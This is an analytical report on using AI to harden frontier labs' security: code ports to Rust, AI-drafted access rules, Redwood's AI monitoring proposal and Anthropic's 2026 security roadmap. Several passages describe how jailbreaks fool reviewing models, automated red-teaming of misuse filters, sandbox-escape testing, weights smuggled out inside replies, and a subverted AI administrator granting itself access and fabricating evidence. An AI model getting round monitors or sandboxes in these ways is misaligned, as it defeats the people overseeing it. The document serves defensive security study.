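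Sumner counted 19 regressions, or things that the port broke, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside a certain kind of check in every version of a program, while Rust leaves the equivalent out of the version that users get. One such check also did necessary work, which silently stopped after the port.

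Another regression came from a placeholder number that nobody replaced, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit, which exposed an old bug carried over from the Zig code that made Bun try to write just past the end of a list. The Rust version checked the list's length and stopped with an error. The Zig version had no such checks on macOS and Linux, so the same bug would have overwritten memory there.

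### From merge to release

Anthropic put the new Bun into Claude Code on June 17, about a month after the merge. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) reports finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy in July. Other Bun users had to wait for a stable release. On June 24 Sumner promised it for July 7, but it missed that date and the later ones that Piirainen lists. It came out on August 20, 98 days after the merge.

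The project was accumulating open pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone normally reviews before they go in. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 from the project's bot on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. By mid-August, Piirainen counted over 5,000 on the project as a whole. Lockwood also thought the true cost was far above $165,000, perhaps approaching $800,000, though his estimate assumed that the team was still spending $10,000 a day.

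The port doesn't account for all of the delay. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced fixes for over 2,900 issues and many new features in the same release. Version 1.4.1 then fixed another 202 issues by Bun's count, and Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) reported 166 more fixes in October. None of these totals separates bugs introduced by the port from older ones.

The port took 109 days to reach a stable release, about ten times the 11 days reported in headlines but less than a third of the year that Sumner expected a port by hand to take. AI brought the finishing date forward, but most of the 109 days came after the code was written.

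### A billion lines

The Bun port moved 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. The table applies Bun's pace, measured to three different end dates, to a codebase of one billion lines, a size IFP says leading labs' codebases can reach.

| Bun's pace, measured to | Days from start | Lines a day | A billion lines, one effort | A hundred efforts in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, with all tests passing | 11 | 48,700 | 56 years | 7 months |
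| Use in Claude Code | 45 | 11,900 | 230 years | 2.3 years |
| Stable public release | 109 | 4,900 | 557 years | 5.6 years |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, since a team can start its next port while it waits for bug reports on the previous one. At Bun's 31 cents a line, the model usage for a billion lines would cost about $310 million, which is expensive but affordable for a large lab. Finding a hundred engineers who know their part of the code as well as Sumner knew Bun would be harder.

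Someone then has to review the rewritten code. At 2,400 lines a day, a generous estimate for a careful reviewer, a billion lines would take one person about 1,900 years of work. Sumner read a lot of the Bun code himself but relied mainly on the tests and the copies of Claude that reviewed it. A lab defending against a state might not accept that, because copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws.

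A lab needs to rewrite only some of its code. Much of it has no access to the weights, and much of the rest is probably in Python, which already manages memory automatically. The best candidates are the C and C++ programs that load or decrypt the weights, answer outside requests or keep other software isolated. If those came to two million lines, rewriting them would take roughly four ports the size of Bun. Four teams working in parallel at Bun's pace would finish in under four months, compared with about a year by hand.

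In the earlier example of a lab that needs no new building, staff vetting took 10 months. If that lab also needed these four ports and had finished its other code work, it would finish in month 12 if it did the ports by hand. With AI, it would finish in month 10, when the vetting ends.

The comparison assumes that the lab's code is as easy to port as Bun. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely writes that a repeat would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. Of these, a lab would most likely lack the tests, since internal tools rarely have over a million checks, and it would have to write them before porting. A model could draft them from the old program's behavior, but they would then treat the old program's bugs as correct.

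A lab can't port closed firmware and drivers, just as it can't patch them, because it has neither the source code nor the vendor's signature. Under the IFP proposal, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite compiled programs directly. This might one day remove the need for source code, but the lab would still need the vendor's signature.

### Translating C, and proving the result

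Most of the software underneath a lab's systems, including nearly all of the Linux kernel, is written in C. DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) program funds research on automating the conversion, and IFP has proposed that DARPA expand it.

Older tools could already translate C to Rust mechanically, but with little benefit. In tests reported in *AdaTrans* (2026), the widely used tool c2rust put 97.94 percent of its output inside unsafe blocks, leaving the compiler almost nothing to check. AdaTrans uses a language model instead. When the compiler rejects a translation, AdaTrans looks up repair advice for that type of error and asks the model to try again. Only one of roughly 84 successful translations in each run contained any unsafe code.

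The improvement over c2rust seems to come mostly from using a language model, rather than from the repair advice the paper credits. In the paper's tests, a language model produced unsafe code in 1.05 percent of programs without the advice and 1.19 percent with it.

A machine-checked proof can cover every case, while tests only sample a program's behavior. An engineer first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program checks every step. If this works, a person has to read the specification but not the code or the proof. That would make AI-written code much easier to trust, because a wrong proof fails the check. The remaining risk is that the specification leaves something out.

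*Heimdall* (2026) applies formal verification to a narrow but sensitive job, translating eBPF programs into Rust. These are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, which screens them with its own verifier before they start. That verifier checks only certain properties, so Heimdall also scans each translation for unsafe constructs that can corrupt a program even after it has passed. If the scan finds one, Heimdall rejects the translation and tells the model which rule it broke and where, so that it can try again. The rules allow unsafe writes to two kinds of data store, because the library Heimdall uses has no safe way to write to them.

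KaPilot works on unsafe Rust, the problem left over from Bun's port. It uses a language model to write specifications that people would otherwise have to write by hand, and a tool called Kani then checks the code against them. A lab would still want an engineer to read the specifications, since one that is too weak would let bad code through.

IFP says DARPA should "double down on" formal verification so that organizations without experts in it can use it. Until then, a lab can most plausibly use proofs on small components, such as the code that decides whether a request may read the weights, and will depend on tests and reviewers for everything else.

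### More code than people can review

Other software teams face the same limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows where the extra work can pile up inside one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2.

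Some of that rise would have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, they estimated the gain from AI at 1.46 times, but two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain results. Developers also chose when to start using the tools, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

The strain on reviewers is easier to see. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment by a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

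Quality didn't visibly suffer. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss the flaws that matter most to a lab, because developers don't reverse or fix vulnerabilities they haven't noticed.

AI developers' public code follows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated that gap. Among people running fleets of coding agents, the review rate fell from around 50 percent in early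 2024 to below 30 percent.

When people do review AI-written code, it can take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

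A lab can't copy these habits for the code that protects its weights, because an insider, or an attacker who has taken over an engineer's account, could exploit a reviewer who approves changes without comment. A person will still have to read every change to that code, which limits how much AI can speed up the work but also gives the lab another reason to keep that code small.

The age of the code matters too. In He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. But much of the code a lab has to harden is old, and Bun was an unusually easy case because it had a huge test suite and its original author was in charge.

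## Writing and reviewing access rules: Redwood's 2024 proposal

Even flawless code can't protect model weights if too many people have permission to copy them. The usual remedy is least privilege, but companies often apply it loosely because somebody has to write, debug and update all the access rules. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (June 2024), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research suggested that AI could remove that obstacle. He argued that people who worried about weight security had overlooked that a lab will have powerful AI to help guard its weights by the time they are most worth stealing.

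Shlegeris agreed that AI could help find bugs, but his argument was about the cost of labor. Some security policies would work in principle but need too many staff, or need guards who would themselves have to be watched. Cheap AI labor might make those policies affordable. He concentrated on insiders because most outside attackers start by taking over an insider's account. He also assumed that the AI itself wasn't trying to cause harm.

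### Four measures against insiders

Shlegeris would first have an AI review everything that staff do on sensitive machines. When an engineer types a command, a model checks it in context. If the command looks very suspicious, the model blocks it and alerts a colleague. If it looks only a little odd, the command runs and the model flags it for later review. Some companies already require a second person to approve sensitive operations, but they can't afford to have people check every command.

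Another measure, which he calls trust displacement, removes people's access altogether. An engineer who maintains servers may hold administrator rights that would also let them copy the weights. The engineer would instead describe the job in English, and an AI administrator would carry it out. Shlegeris thought this might work where monitoring fails. A skilled insider could write a command whose harmful effect a monitoring model misses, but would find it harder to cause the same harm through a plain English request that the AI administrator turns into commands.

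AI could also write the detailed permissions that least privilege requires and investigate every alert. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 engineers each type 200 commands a day and the monitoring model wrongly flags one in a thousand, the lab gets 200 false alarms a day. Investigating each one for 15 minutes would occupy six people full time. If a model could close nine in ten false alarms, people would have five hours of work left each day, although the model might also close a real alert.

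### A hundred lines of SELinux

Shlegeris's example of detailed permissions is SELinux, a set of security tools for Linux. *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that SELinux labels every program and file and denies any interaction between them unless a rule allows it. A basic rule names the program's type, the type of the resource it may use, and the operations it may perform on that resource.

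Suppose an engineer has a script that collects error logs from a cluster, compresses them and sends them to a storage server. The engineer gives the script its own type, with no permissions, and runs it. SELinux blocks the script from reading its settings file, so the script stops. The engineer finds the refusal in the system's records, checks the file's label, writes a rule allowing the script to read files of that type, and runs it again. This time the script reads its settings but can't open the log folder. Later runs fail when it tries to create a temporary file, then when it tries to start the compression program, and then when it tries to connect to the network.

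Even when the script runs to the end, the rules may be incomplete. If the storage server is down one night, the script might try to save a copy locally, which nobody tested, and SELinux will block it. The engineer can shorten the cycle by having SELinux record violations without blocking them, then converting the records into rules, but those rules would allow everything the script did, including anything it should not have done. The engineer may also be tempted to finish sooner by granting access to a whole class of files.

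If each round takes five minutes and reveals one missing rule, a script that needs a hundred rules takes an engineer more than eight hours. A lab with 500 such scripts would need about two years of one engineer's time, and any change to a script could mean repeating the process. A model that finished a round in 20 seconds would need about half an hour per script, and the lab could run many copies at once.

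According to Shlegeris, almost nobody outside the military uses SELinux because it is so annoying to configure. Companies that use a similar tool tend to choose AppArmor, which is easier but generally considered less secure. He slightly overstated how rare SELinux is, since Android 11 came with it turned on. But Android also shows how hard the rules are to get right. *Automated SELinux RBAC Policy Verification Using SMT* (2023) describes a rule that wrongly let system apps write to a type of file, which was published as a vulnerability in 2021.

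### What AI gets wrong when it writes permissions

Cloud services pose the same problem on a larger scale. Amazon Web Services (AWS) denies every request that no rule allows, and rules can allow more than 20,000 distinct actions. AWS offers ready-made sets of permissions, but they are very broad. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of writing narrower permissions. They work at Amazon and built one of the tools they compared.

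They first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write permissions for ten small programs, each in four programming languages. With a plain prompt, 25 percent of the sets of permissions let the program run. The model often left blanks for the names of files or databases, which made the rules invalid. When they told it to use a wildcard, a symbol that matches any name, wherever it didn't know the right one, the share rose to 90 percent. Adding unrelated project files to the prompt lowered the share to 83 percent.

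One program failed in nearly every run because the model left out a permission that the code never mentions. The program called one service, which then needed an encryption key from another on the program's behalf. Across all the prompts, the model allowed about 1.45 times as many actions as the programs needed. The best possible choice of Amazon's ready-made permission sets allowed 51 times as many as needed.

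The team then tried the permissions on 12 parts of a working chatbot. The table shows the total number of actions allowed across all 12, using the median of five trials for Claude.

| Who wrote the permissions | Parts that worked in every trial | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's developers | already in use | 937 |
| Claude, plain prompt | 1 of 12 | 420 |
| Claude, told to use wildcards | 11 of 12 | 814 |
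| Amazon's tool, without a language model | 11 of 12 | 586 |

With the better prompt, Claude allowed 13 percent fewer actions than the developers had. For one part, though, it allowed 186 actions, compared with the developers' 22. It sometimes granted every action in a service, and one such grant covered 148 actions.

These counts leave out which data each action applies to. A program whose only permission is to read any file in storage would score very well, but it could copy the weights. Claude's wildcards and Amazon's tool both tend to leave the range of data broad, so a lab would have to narrow it by hand or with another tool.

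Amazon's tool looks up each call in a program's code in Amazon's own records, so the same code always gets the same permissions unless the records change. Filieri and colleagues note that some organizations refuse to let a language model write their access rules because its answers vary. With Amazon's tool, a coding assistant can request the permissions without writing them itself. Amazon has since extended the tool to files that describe a whole planned set of cloud infrastructure (AWS, *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files*, 2026). AWS still describes the output as a starting point for people to review and narrow.

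A missing permission usually gets noticed because the program fails and someone complains, but a rule that is too broad causes no error. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), two Apple researchers, checked for both problems in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*. They gave Claude 372 access requirements in plain English and asked for rules in Rego, a common policy language. With a single prompt, 15.3 percent of the requirements got rules that passed every check. Breaking each requirement into parts and sending errors back for correction raised this to 50.3 percent.

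The low figure for the single prompt mostly reflects the 295 of 372 requirements for which the model wrote no rules. The mistakes in the 77 sets of rules it did write were more dangerous. It wrote an active prohibition for only three of the eight requirements that forbade something, which matters if some other rule grants the access. It included the restriction for only two of the five requirements that limited people to their own records. The longer process got seven of eight and five of five right. These samples are tiny. All 77 sets of rules compiled, so checking only that the rules were valid would have missed the mistakes. The researchers also warn that one system wrote both the rules and the tests, so the same misreading could affect both.

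In *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote access rules for 228 real software projects from their code, comments and documentation, and a different model wrote test requests with the expected answers. After automatic correction, at least 99 percent of the rules were valid. The rules gave the expected answer 98 to 99.6 percent of the time in OpenFGA, a language in which most decisions depend on one condition or none, but only 76 to 80 percent of the time in Rego, where over a third of the decisions depended on six conditions or more.

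Some of those disagreements came from faulty tests, since people who checked a sample of 390 tests found between 3 and 9 percent of them wrong. The tests also covered only part of each set of rules. The developers' own rules were a poor standard for comparison, since between 41 and 56 percent of them failed their language's validity check, although in one project the only problem was a missing configuration file. Writing and testing the rules for a project took about five minutes and cost at most $1.57.

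In one of the projects, a photo-sharing app, the developers had let a single named user view a certain album. The AI-written rule let any logged-in user view it, which Mostofa and colleagues counted as a sensible generalization. The same change to a folder of model weights would be a serious breach. The model couldn't have known which user to allow, because the names appeared only in the rules that the researchers had withheld. Better models may not remove this limit, since code shows what a program needs to do but often not who should be able to use it, so someone at the lab has to decide that.

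AI also makes mistakes when it repairs existing rules. In tests for *CloudFix* (2025), smaller open models dropped prohibitions and restrictions on network addresses while fixing cloud permissions, and they did worse as the number of requests grew. These models were weaker than those a frontier lab would use, but they made the same kinds of mistakes that Claude made with a single prompt.

### People who review the drafts

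A lab can let AI draft the rules and leave the decisions to its administrators. Bono, Cheng and Lozano tested this at Microsoft, which sells the AI agent they used (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, 2025). They hired 162 freelance administrators to work on sign-in rules for a simulated small organization and gave about half of them the agent's suggestions. Those with the agent scored 48 percent higher on accuracy and took 43 percent less time to reach the same accuracy.

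Administrators gained most on the task closest to a security review, which was spotting the standard protections the organization lacked. Their average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46, where 1 means finding every gap with no false alarms. That is a big improvement, but 0.46 is still too low for a lab defending against a state to rely on. Bono and colleagues didn't measure whether people leaned on the agent too much, so the trial doesn't show how often an administrator would approve a bad suggestion.

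Labs also have to introduce new rules carefully, because a mistake could lock out the whole company. Microsoft's agent recommends a five-phase rollout that starts with small, low-risk groups, so administrators can see the effects before they enforce a rule on everyone. AI can plan the rollout, but the lab still has to wait for people to try the new rules in each phase.

For a lab, the number of rules may be a bigger obstacle. The 500 scripts in the SELinux example would have 50,000 rules in total. At one minute a rule, a person would need about five months to read them all, a fifth of the time needed to write them by hand. So even if AI drafted the rules instantly, the job would go only five times faster, and a tired reviewer would miss things.

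Software can check some properties of the rules for the reviewer. The SELinux verification work that examined the Android flaw translates rules into logical statements that a program can test. Filieri and colleagues describe an Amazon tool, Zelkova, that can prove whether one set of cloud permissions is broader than another. A lab could use similar tools to check that no combination of rules lets anyone outside a short list read the weights. Its security staff would still have to agree on the list and read the rules closest to the weights, but could leave most of the 50,000 rules to automatic checks.

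### Whether to trust the reviewing model

People and programs can check the rules an AI drafts before they take effect. A model that approves commands or holds the administrator's access itself acts immediately, so an attacker gains something as soon as they fool it. Shlegeris called jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, a crucial problem. He hoped labs would learn to make models that resist them or build classifiers that detect when a model has been fooled.

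He also thought the measures might still work without such a model, because an insider can't keep trying. If the lab catches and fires a spy on the first attempt, it doesn't matter that the hundredth would have worked. He conceded that spies could practice at home on public models, or have a state do the research for them. This weakens the argument considerably if the reviewing model resembles one that the lab sells. An outsider using a stolen account also has less to lose than an employee, since the lab can close the account but can't fire the attacker.

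He also replied that some jobs don't require showing the model any text an attacker wrote. For example, a model investigating odd network traffic could look at times, volumes and destinations without seeing the contents. This is a sound precaution, but it helps less with monitoring commands, because there the model has to judge the text itself.

A commenter on *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* raised a broader objection, arguing that a more powerful security system is a better target. Spies already pursue system administrators for their access, and an attacker who subverted an AI administrator could use it to grant more permissions, delete records and even fabricate evidence against whoever noticed. The commenter also doubted that a lab could safely have AI invent a whole new security design, because the lab might miss the same weaknesses as its models.

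The objection is strongest against trust displacement, which concentrates access in one place. Another commenter pointed to an older technique that avoids much of the problem. Engineers build a tool that can perform only a few fixed operations, such as restarting a particular service, and staff use it without holding the underlying access. These tools take so much expert effort to build that companies usually make them only for their most sensitive operations. AI could write more of them, and people could review each one before it went into use. No model would then need standing access to the weights.

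Shlegeris wrote that he was "very unsure" whether the four measures would radically reduce security risk overall. But he expected that a powerful AI with a very good understanding of a lab's network could drastically reduce the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data. He thought this might make security fairly simple if labs gave it priority, though he said his arguments weren't an airtight case that SL5 would be trivial. He left open whether the models of 2024 were good enough. One commenter guessed that they were nowhere near good enough and would constantly break things even when nobody was trying to fool them. Another thought GPT-4 was already somewhat useful for spotting suspicious actions.

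### Enforcement and habits

Access rules only help if the system enforces them. In a small example from *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (2025), models wrote settings for password rules on Linux, but a separate program enforces those settings and can override any classed as insecure or outdated. A correct settings file can therefore have no effect, so a lab has to check the file and also test whether the machine refuses forbidden requests.

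Monitoring has similar gaps. A commenter with experience of access management noted that many organizations don't record computers' requests to look up internet addresses, because there are so many. If the lab monitors only the standard command line, an insider can avoid the monitoring by using another program. An AI reviewer can judge only what the lab records, and collecting more takes equipment, storage and engineering time. Shlegeris thought a company such as Google or Amazon, which had already invested in this kind of software, would probably be fine. A young lab might have to build it first.

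The rules also need upkeep. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of cloud applications, points out that permissions that start out secure can become too broad when the cloud provider splits them into finer ones. A model would be well suited to rechecking every rule each week, because the work is tedious and a person would probably put it off.

The same commenter considered staff habits the hardest part. Good access management requires working out how people could do their jobs with less access than they now have, and people resist changes that add steps. Employees at a lab moving as fast as it can may threaten to leave for a competitor over such changes. The commenter thought AI could reduce this resistance if asking it to do a task were faster or more reliable than doing it by hand. Shlegeris wrote in 2024 that labs weren't planning measures of this kind, though Anthropic has since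 adopted automated review of infrastructure changes.

In the earlier schedule for a lab that needs no new building, access rules took 12 months by hand. If the lab saved only the 43 percent measured in Microsoft's trial, they would take less than seven months. Once AI had sped up the code work too, the 10 months of staff vetting would determine the length of the schedule. Trust displacement might shorten the vetting, because a lab that gave fewer people access to the weights would need to do fewer of its most thorough background checks.

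## Anthropic's company-wide hardening, February to October 2026

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published goals with target dates for some of its security work, and it logs changes to them. Its staff have had some of the strongest AI models throughout, so the log allows a rare comparison of planned and actual time at a lab with plenty of AI help.

### What Anthropic planned in February

Anthropic (2026) lists the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Many of them need work from departments that report to different managers, and the company hopes that a public date will push those departments to cooperate. The goals aren't binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes them as aims on which the company will publicly grade itself. The policy includes RAND's SL4 only as an industry-wide recommendation, which Anthropic says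 it can't commit to following alone, so the roadmap has no date for SL4 or SL5.

Anthropic's largest security goal, "Leveling up across the board", is a long list of improvements to its internal systems. The company aims to complete a strong majority of them by July 1, 2027. In February it also planned "moonshot" research projects on defending itself against the world's best-resourced attackers. It gave itself until April 1 to choose one to three of them, each of which should answer its main open questions within six months.

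Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old versions of the roadmap, lists seven candidates. One was a small mock-up of the lab's main work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and equally strict physical protection. Another was to study whether the lab could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. Anthropic also considered having staff use models only through interfaces that never expose the raw weights, building software that learns to spot unusual behavior, and finding ways to protect its most valuable training methods.

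One of the two remaining candidates was an assessment of which AI security tools already worked, including tools that find flaws, patch them or detect unusual activity. The other was a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles. It would have set screening criteria and required monitoring and reporting.

Anthropic chose neither, and announced on April 2 that it had begun the mock-up and a project that wasn't on the list of candidates, a way to prove which set of weights had produced a model's output. Anthropic still went on to use AI heavily for security, but the assessment might have given other labs an estimate of which tasks they could hand over to AI.

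Skipping the vetting trial may matter more to the schedule, because vetting is the slowest step for a lab that needs no new building and has sped up its code work. Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by employees or models. That would help monitor people who already have access, but somebody would still have to screen people before they get access.

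### 150 engineers in April

The most intensive work began in early April, when Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. According to Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), the team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were also running so many autonomous agents that the usual access controls and monitoring were inadequate, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

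Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could go back to its old work. Most had done so by early summer.

Several of the resulting controls would hinder a spy who took over an engineer's account. If the engineer had standing access to the weights, the spy could reach them at any hour. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

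The spy might then break into a minor internal service and use it to send requests to the system that holds the weights. This works in networks where services trust any request from inside. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a system that holds weights can refuse requests from services that don't need the weights.

A spy who still manages to copy the weights has to get the copy out of the building. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so the spy needs a destination that somebody has already approved, or a way around the block. The company also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolation around its workloads, and began recording more of what happens on each machine.

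These are changes to software, networks and access rules, where a language model should help most. Yet if all 150 engineers stayed for three months, the push took more than 37 engineer-years, not counting the researchers or the security team. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview when it decided to stop most of its product development, which it probably would not have needed to do if the model could have done most of the hardening. A likely obstacle is that somebody has to know why an old service exists, who still uses it and what will break when it is removed.

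The push also left a large security gap. Most teams had already finished their work when Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its protections fell short.

### Planned and actual dates

The table tracks the roadmap's security-related goals through October 19, when Anthropic last revised it. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Goal | Set | Target | Status on October 19 |
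|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the moonshot projects | February 19 | April 1 | Done by April 2 |
| Isolated environment, first phase | April 2 | May 15, then September 30 | Broadly done on September 30, without matching physical controls |
| Prototype to verify which weights produced an output | April 2 | September 30 | Done on September 30 |
| Automated red-teaming of misuse filters | February 19 | January 1, 2027 | Done on October 6 |
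| Central records of AI development, searched by AI | By May 5 | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Broad security upgrade | By May 5 | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The first phase of the isolated-environment project only required staff to list the components such an environment would need and make a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines, all within 43 days. On May 5, ten days before it was due, Anthropic postponed the deadline to September 30 because it wanted to put the resources into the broad upgrade. The phase took 181 days from start to finish, more than four times as long as planned. AI evidently didn't free enough people or money for both projects to go ahead at once.

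Despite the extra resources, Anthropic kept the same target date for the broad upgrade, July 1, 2027, in the May and October versions of its roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). In May the company expected significant progress within months but not completion. The additional people may have brought the most useful improvements forward, or they may have made up for delays elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap. The target also allows some slack, since Anthropic has to complete only a strong majority of the list and can leave the hardest items until last.

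In October, Anthropic added the physical security of its data centers and the security of the underlying platform to the upgrade, without changing the date. Platform security matters more as the company builds its own data centers and runs software directly on the machines. Physical security depends partly on construction, so adding it could make the upgrade harder to speed up with AI.

The date is also late relative to Anthropic's own forecast of AI progress. In its roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. It expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then, but the broad upgrade isn't among the several it names.

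### Isolated networks, from doubt to prototype

When Anthropic postponed the isolated-environment study in May, it wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It still planned to finish the first phase to get a firmer view.

By October Anthropic staff had built a prototype of the lab's main workflows and infrastructure under extreme security and run real workloads in it to see how much productivity they would lose. They had also looked at which systems would take longest to change before the lab could work behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside world. Anthropic had begun putting the controls from the inventory into production and planned to run inference (answering requests with a finished model) in isolated environments soon.

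The prototype doesn't resolve the doubts from May, because a small test can show that the work is possible under isolation without showing that a whole company can move to it in a year or two. Inference is also probably the easiest part to isolate, because mostly text goes in and out. Researchers, by contrast, constantly bring in new code, data and tools, all of which would have to cross the gap.

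Anthropic hasn't said how much the prototype reduced productivity. That figure would be the project's most useful result for another lab. A lab might accept isolation that slowed its researchers by 5 percent, but at 50 percent it would probably wait until a government or an attack forced it to act.

The April plan included physical security to match the networks, but Anthropic set that aside for other work. The prototype therefore tests what engineers can build in software and provides little evidence about locks, guards or the shielded rooms in the draft SL5 standard. If those turn out to be the slowest part of building an isolated facility, the project has sped up work that doesn't determine when the facility is finished. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the prototype Claude wrote.

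The other moonshot project addresses sabotage. An attacker who got into a lab's systems might alter a model instead of copying it, so that the model quietly worked against the lab. Anthropic wants to be able to check that an output came from the weights it expects, and it has a prototype that does this on production inference.

While building it, the team also began signing all internal token traffic, the text fragments that models take in and produce. A digital signature reveals changes like the hashes on Anthropic's ledger of flaws do, but computing one requires a secret key. The signing has already caught one very rare, harmless error.

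The company first called the project "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because strict proof is only one of several ways to be confident that nobody has tampered with the stream. Inference verification does not prevent an attacker from copying the weights, but it might make it harder to smuggle them out in pieces hidden inside ordinary-looking replies, because the thief would have to alter those replies.

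### Red-teaming in two days

Anthropic's clearest gain from AI came on a different problem, finding jailbreaks that get past its classifiers. These filters block requests for help with biological weapons, among other things, and Anthropic pays outsiders bounties for finding ways around them. In February it set out to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined, though it was only moderately confident that this would work.

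Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran between April 20 and September 11. The comparison used eight questions that the filters should have blocked and three generations of filter, for 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

This tested filters that stop customers from misusing Claude, not the protection of the weights, which a thief could run without any filters.

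The comparison is also Anthropic's own, since the company built the system, ran the bounties and judged the results. In October it had not yet published the detailed account it promised. "Weeks to months" is how long the bounties were open, not how many hours participants spent on them. Still, a result of 24 out of 24 against the best of many people is hard to explain by generous grading.

Jailbreaking suits an automated attacker because each attempt produces a result in moments, uses few resources, and needs nobody's approval. Parts of weight security have the same features. A model can attack a copy of a sandbox all night without disturbing anyone, but it can't as easily find out whether 40 engineers could do their jobs without access to a certain server.

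Even here, Anthropic saved less time than the speed of its system would suggest. It reached the goal in 229 days instead of the 316 it had allowed, a saving of 28 percent. The automated attacks took a day or two, but the bounties that supplied the human results ran until September 11, so even a faster system couldn't have let the company complete this comparison much sooner.

Finding jailbreaks also doesn't fix the misuse classifiers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers weren't yet good enough for them (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He didn't say whether the automated system had exposed the problem.

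### What Claude did and what people did

Anthropic says that since developing Mythos Preview, it has used its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes that isolate training and evaluation from its production systems. It recommends a procedure for this to outside testers and says it follows the same practices internally. The model first checks the sandbox's configuration for mistakes. People then instruct it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. This test runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox.

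Automated reviewers, presumably Claude models too, check changes to infrastructure code before they take effect, and other automated monitors check what the company's internal agents have done. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August classes code review as a blocking intervention, along with sandboxing and weight security, and treats monitoring after the fact separately.

Claude also seems to have found most of the flaws in Anthropic's own systems. In November Amodei wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in those systems (quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*). He called the number representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry and said Anthropic would use its best models to find and fix more.

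Open-source maintainers had patched far fewer of Project Glasswing's findings by then. The contrast fits the pattern at Mozilla, which owned the code it was fixing. But the quoted passage doesn't break down Amodei's figure by severity, and an "issue" could be anything from a flaw that exposes the weights to a slightly too permissive setting.

Anthropic is also replacing some third-party software with its own, and Claude is speeding up that work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. After a replacement, the lab no longer has to merge other people's updates into a patched copy, but its engineers become the only people who look for bugs in the new program.

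People decided to start the push, chose who would move and set the exit criteria. They presumably also negotiated with each team over which accounts and services it could lose.

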